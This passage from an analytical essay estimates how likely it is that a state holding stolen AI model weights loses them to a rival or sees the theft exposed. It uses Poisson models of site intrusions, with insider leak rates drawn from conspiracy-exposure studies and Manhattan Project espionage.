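- *n* is the number of independent sites that hold the weights. The cases below use 1, 5 and 30, which roughly match a single guarded cluster, a research programme, and wide use with separate installations.
- *r* is the number of times a year that one rival service gets into a given site, on average. The assumed value is 0.05, or once in twenty years.
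- *q* is the chance that an intrusion yields a working copy. The assumed value is 0.2, or one in five.

Multiplying the three gives the average number of working copies the rival takes in a year. At thirty sites, it gets in 1.5 times a year and takes 0.3 copies. To turn that average into a probability, the calculation uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare, independent events. As Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, explains, if events happen λ times on average, the chance of exactly *x* events is λˣe^(−λ)/*x*!. With *x* set to zero, this becomes e^(−λ), the chance that nothing happens. The yearly chance of leakage is therefore

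1 − exp(−*nrq*).

For thirty sites, exp(−0.3) is about 0.74, so the rival has a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one copy. Without *q*, the formula gives the chance of at least one intrusion, 1 − exp(−*nr*).

| Sites | At least one intrusion in a year | Working copy taken from the thief | Working copy from either the thief or the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 11% |
| 5 | 22% | 5% | 14% |
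| 30 | 78% | 26% | 33% |

The intrusion figures are an upper limit on detection by this route, since a service cannot see what is at a site it never gets into. Detection by other means, such as the original developer's logs, would be additional.

These figures are for one rival in one year. Three equally capable rivals, or one rival that keeps trying for three years, would raise the chance of leakage to 3, 14 and 59 per cent. If a copy is worth having only for the first six months, the chance that one rival gets it in time is 0.5, 2.5 and 14 per cent.

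### Adding the chance of robbing the developer

The last column of the table assumes that the second state already has a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the model directly from the original developer. It fails to get a copy only if both routes fail, so its total chance is 1 − 0.9 × exp(−*nrq*). If the thief keeps the weights at one site, the second state's chance rises by only about one percentage point, but if the thief keeps them at thirty sites, it more than triples. At about eleven sites, the second state is as likely to succeed by stealing from the thief as by stealing from the developer.

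The 10 per cent is also a guess, because RAND's security levels do not translate into yearly probabilities. The better the developer's security, the more the thief's handling of the weights matters. If the chance of direct theft were 1 per cent, thirty sites would add 26 percentage points to it. If it were 50 per cent, they would add 13, because the second state would often have the model already.

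Suppose the developer discovers the first theft and improves its security enough to halve the chance of direct theft to 5 per cent. The second state's total chance is then about 6 per cent with one site and just under 10 per cent with five, compared with 10 per cent before the first theft. Only the thirty-site case, at 30 per cent, leaves it clearly better off. The calculation also assumes that the second state puts full effort into both routes, but a real intelligence service might have to choose between them.

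### How much the guesses matter

The guesses about security matter as much as the number of sites. The next table compares the original assumptions with those for a careful thief and a careless one.

| Sites | Careful thief (*r* = 0.01, *q* = 0.05) | Original assumptions (*r* = 0.05, *q* = 0.2) | Careless thief (*r* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 39% |
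| 30 | 1.5% | 26% | 95% |

One careless site is about six times as likely to leak as thirty careful ones. In every column, spreading the weights to more sites increases the risk, but only if security stays the same.

Experts give very wide ranges when they estimate such inputs for ordinary hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks an extortion attack into steps and gives each a low, a most likely and a high chance of success, such as 25, 60 and 90 per cent for getting in. Multiplying the most likely values for the seven steps from running malicious code to getting the data out gives about 13 per cent, not far from the 20 per cent assumed here for *q*. The low values give 0.7 per cent and the high ones 53 per cent. For five sites with *r* at 0.05, that range would put the yearly chance of leakage anywhere from 0.2 to 12 per cent. Multiplying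 all the low or all the high values exaggerates the spread, because the steps are unlikely to all go badly or all go well. The estimates also concern criminals who rob ordinary organisations, and they may not apply at all to a spy service trying to copy terabytes from a guarded cluster.

Intrusion rates also differ between sites, which the formula can include by adding up each site's own rate instead of multiplying one rate by *n*. Suppose four sites each suffer an intrusion once in a hundred years, and a fifth, run by a contractor, suffers one every four years. The yearly chance of at least one intrusion is 25 per cent, mostly because of the contractor's site. Removing the weights from that site would cut the chance to 4 per cent, while closing one of the others would hardly change it.

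Independence is harder to fix, because thirty sites may share administrators or software. In the extreme case, all thirty always fail together, still at a rate of 0.05 a year each, and behave like a single site. The chance of at least one intrusion is then 5 per cent, not 78. But sharing usually also creates a new way in. If one administrator manages five sites, and hackers steal that administrator's password once every five years on average, this adds 0.2 intrusions a year to the 0.25 from the sites themselves. The chance of leakage then rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Sharing helps the thief only if central management improves security by more than the shared password weakens it.

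Detection also requires the watcher to recognise the model as stolen. If *s* is the chance that an intrusion leads to recognition, the yearly chance of detection by this route is 1 − exp(−*nrs*). With *s* at 0.1, the three cases fall from 5, 22 and 78 per cent to 0.5, 2.5 and 14 per cent. With *s* at 0.5, they fall to 2.5, 12 and 53 per cent. A US service with the developer's help would probably have a higher *s* than a Russian one. It might also have a higher *r*, so the estimates of leakage and detection should use different rates if different countries are doing the watching.

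### People who might talk

People who know about a theft can reveal it even if no rival ever gets into a site. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how likely people are to expose a shared secret, in order to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. Its lowest estimate is that each person who keeps a secret has about a 4 in a million chance per year of exposing it, by accident or on purpose. At that rate, a secret shared by 50 people has a 0.02 per cent chance of coming out in a year, and one shared by 20,000 has about an 8 per cent chance.

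Grimes worked backwards from three American scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. He then calculated the rate per person this implied, given the number of people and years involved. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 and a period of six years, which gives 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million, sixty times the PRISM rate.

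Most of the 30,000 NSA employees presumably knew nothing about PRISM. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher, and 50 people would have a 2 per cent chance of exposing the secret in a year. Grimes chose large headcounts to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. That suits his argument but makes his figure a poor central estimate for a thief state.

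Another criticism, made by Hagen (2022) in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is that the figure may be too high because Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts outweigh it. Hagen also argues that the three cases are too different to support a general rate. The Tuskegee doctors, for instance, published their findings in medical journals. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them, but accepts that they worked for the institutions concerned.

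The mathematics has problems too, but they hardly affect the two results above. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula for groups that shrink as members die. Groups of constant size were unaffected. His formula for those groups,

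*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)),

where *p* is the yearly rate per person, *N* the number of people and *t* the number of years, has a weakness of its own. It treats the yearly chance of at least one leak as if it were the average number of leaks. This makes little difference when the chance is small. But with the FBI rate and 20,000 people, it gives 63 per cent for the first year, although the chance that at least one person leaks is over 99 per cent.

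*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses essentially the same rate, converted to weeks, but adds no new cases, so the rate is still based on three scandals.

### When spies recruit

Grimes deliberately left out exposure by outsiders. A thief state also faces foreign intelligence services looking for recruits, and the wartime American atomic bomb project shows how much they can raise the leak rate. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identify an army technician, Oscar Seborer, as a fourth Soviet spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, alongside Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* puts the town's population at 6,000 by 1945. Four spies among 6,000 people over three years is about 220 per million people per year, more than fifty times Grimes's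 lowest figure. The true rate was probably higher, because the population was smaller in the early years and not everyone in the town worked on the bomb.

Los Alamos is an extreme case, and historians study it because spies got in. But it shows that counting public scandals can miss spying. The FBI first heard of Seborer's spying in the mid-1950s, through an informant among American communists, after he had fled to the Soviet bloc. His role stayed hidden from the public for about seventy years. A spy at a thief state's laboratory could likewise give a rival the weights without the thief or the public finding out.

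The rate also depends on what counts as a leak. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* cites an official history that records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. If it had employed that many for three years, the 1,500 cases would come to about 4 per thousand people per year, a thousand times Grimes's figure. Most of the leaks were probably too minor to reveal the whole project, so this rate is far too high to use for the exposure of a theft.

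The table uses the simpler formula 1 − exp(−*Np*), which avoids the problem with large groups.

| Basis for the rate | Rate per million people per year | Chance in a year with 50 people | Chance in a year with 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's lowest case | 4 | 0.02% | 8% |
| Known spies at Los Alamos | About 220 | 1% | 99% |
| Grimes's highest case | 245 | 1% | 99% |
| All recorded leaks in the atomic project | About 4,000 | 18% | Almost 100% |

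Spies more often volunteer than are recruited by foreign services. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 60 per cent volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 per cent of the rest, or about a quarter of the 67. The study includes only people whom the authorities identified, so it may miss the most successful recruits. But across a whole country, recruiters seem to increase the number of spies, though not several-fold. The effect could be much larger at a single laboratory if a rival knew that the laboratory held a frontier model and concentrated its recruiters there.

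The estimate from any of these rates depends on whom the thief counts. Twenty thousand officials may use the model, but if the state tells them its own engineers built it, perhaps only 50 people know about the theft. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance that one of those 50 will reveal it is 0.02 per cent a year, compared with 8 per cent if all 20,000 knew. The other officials can still give the theft away by passing the model's answers to someone who recognises which model wrote them.
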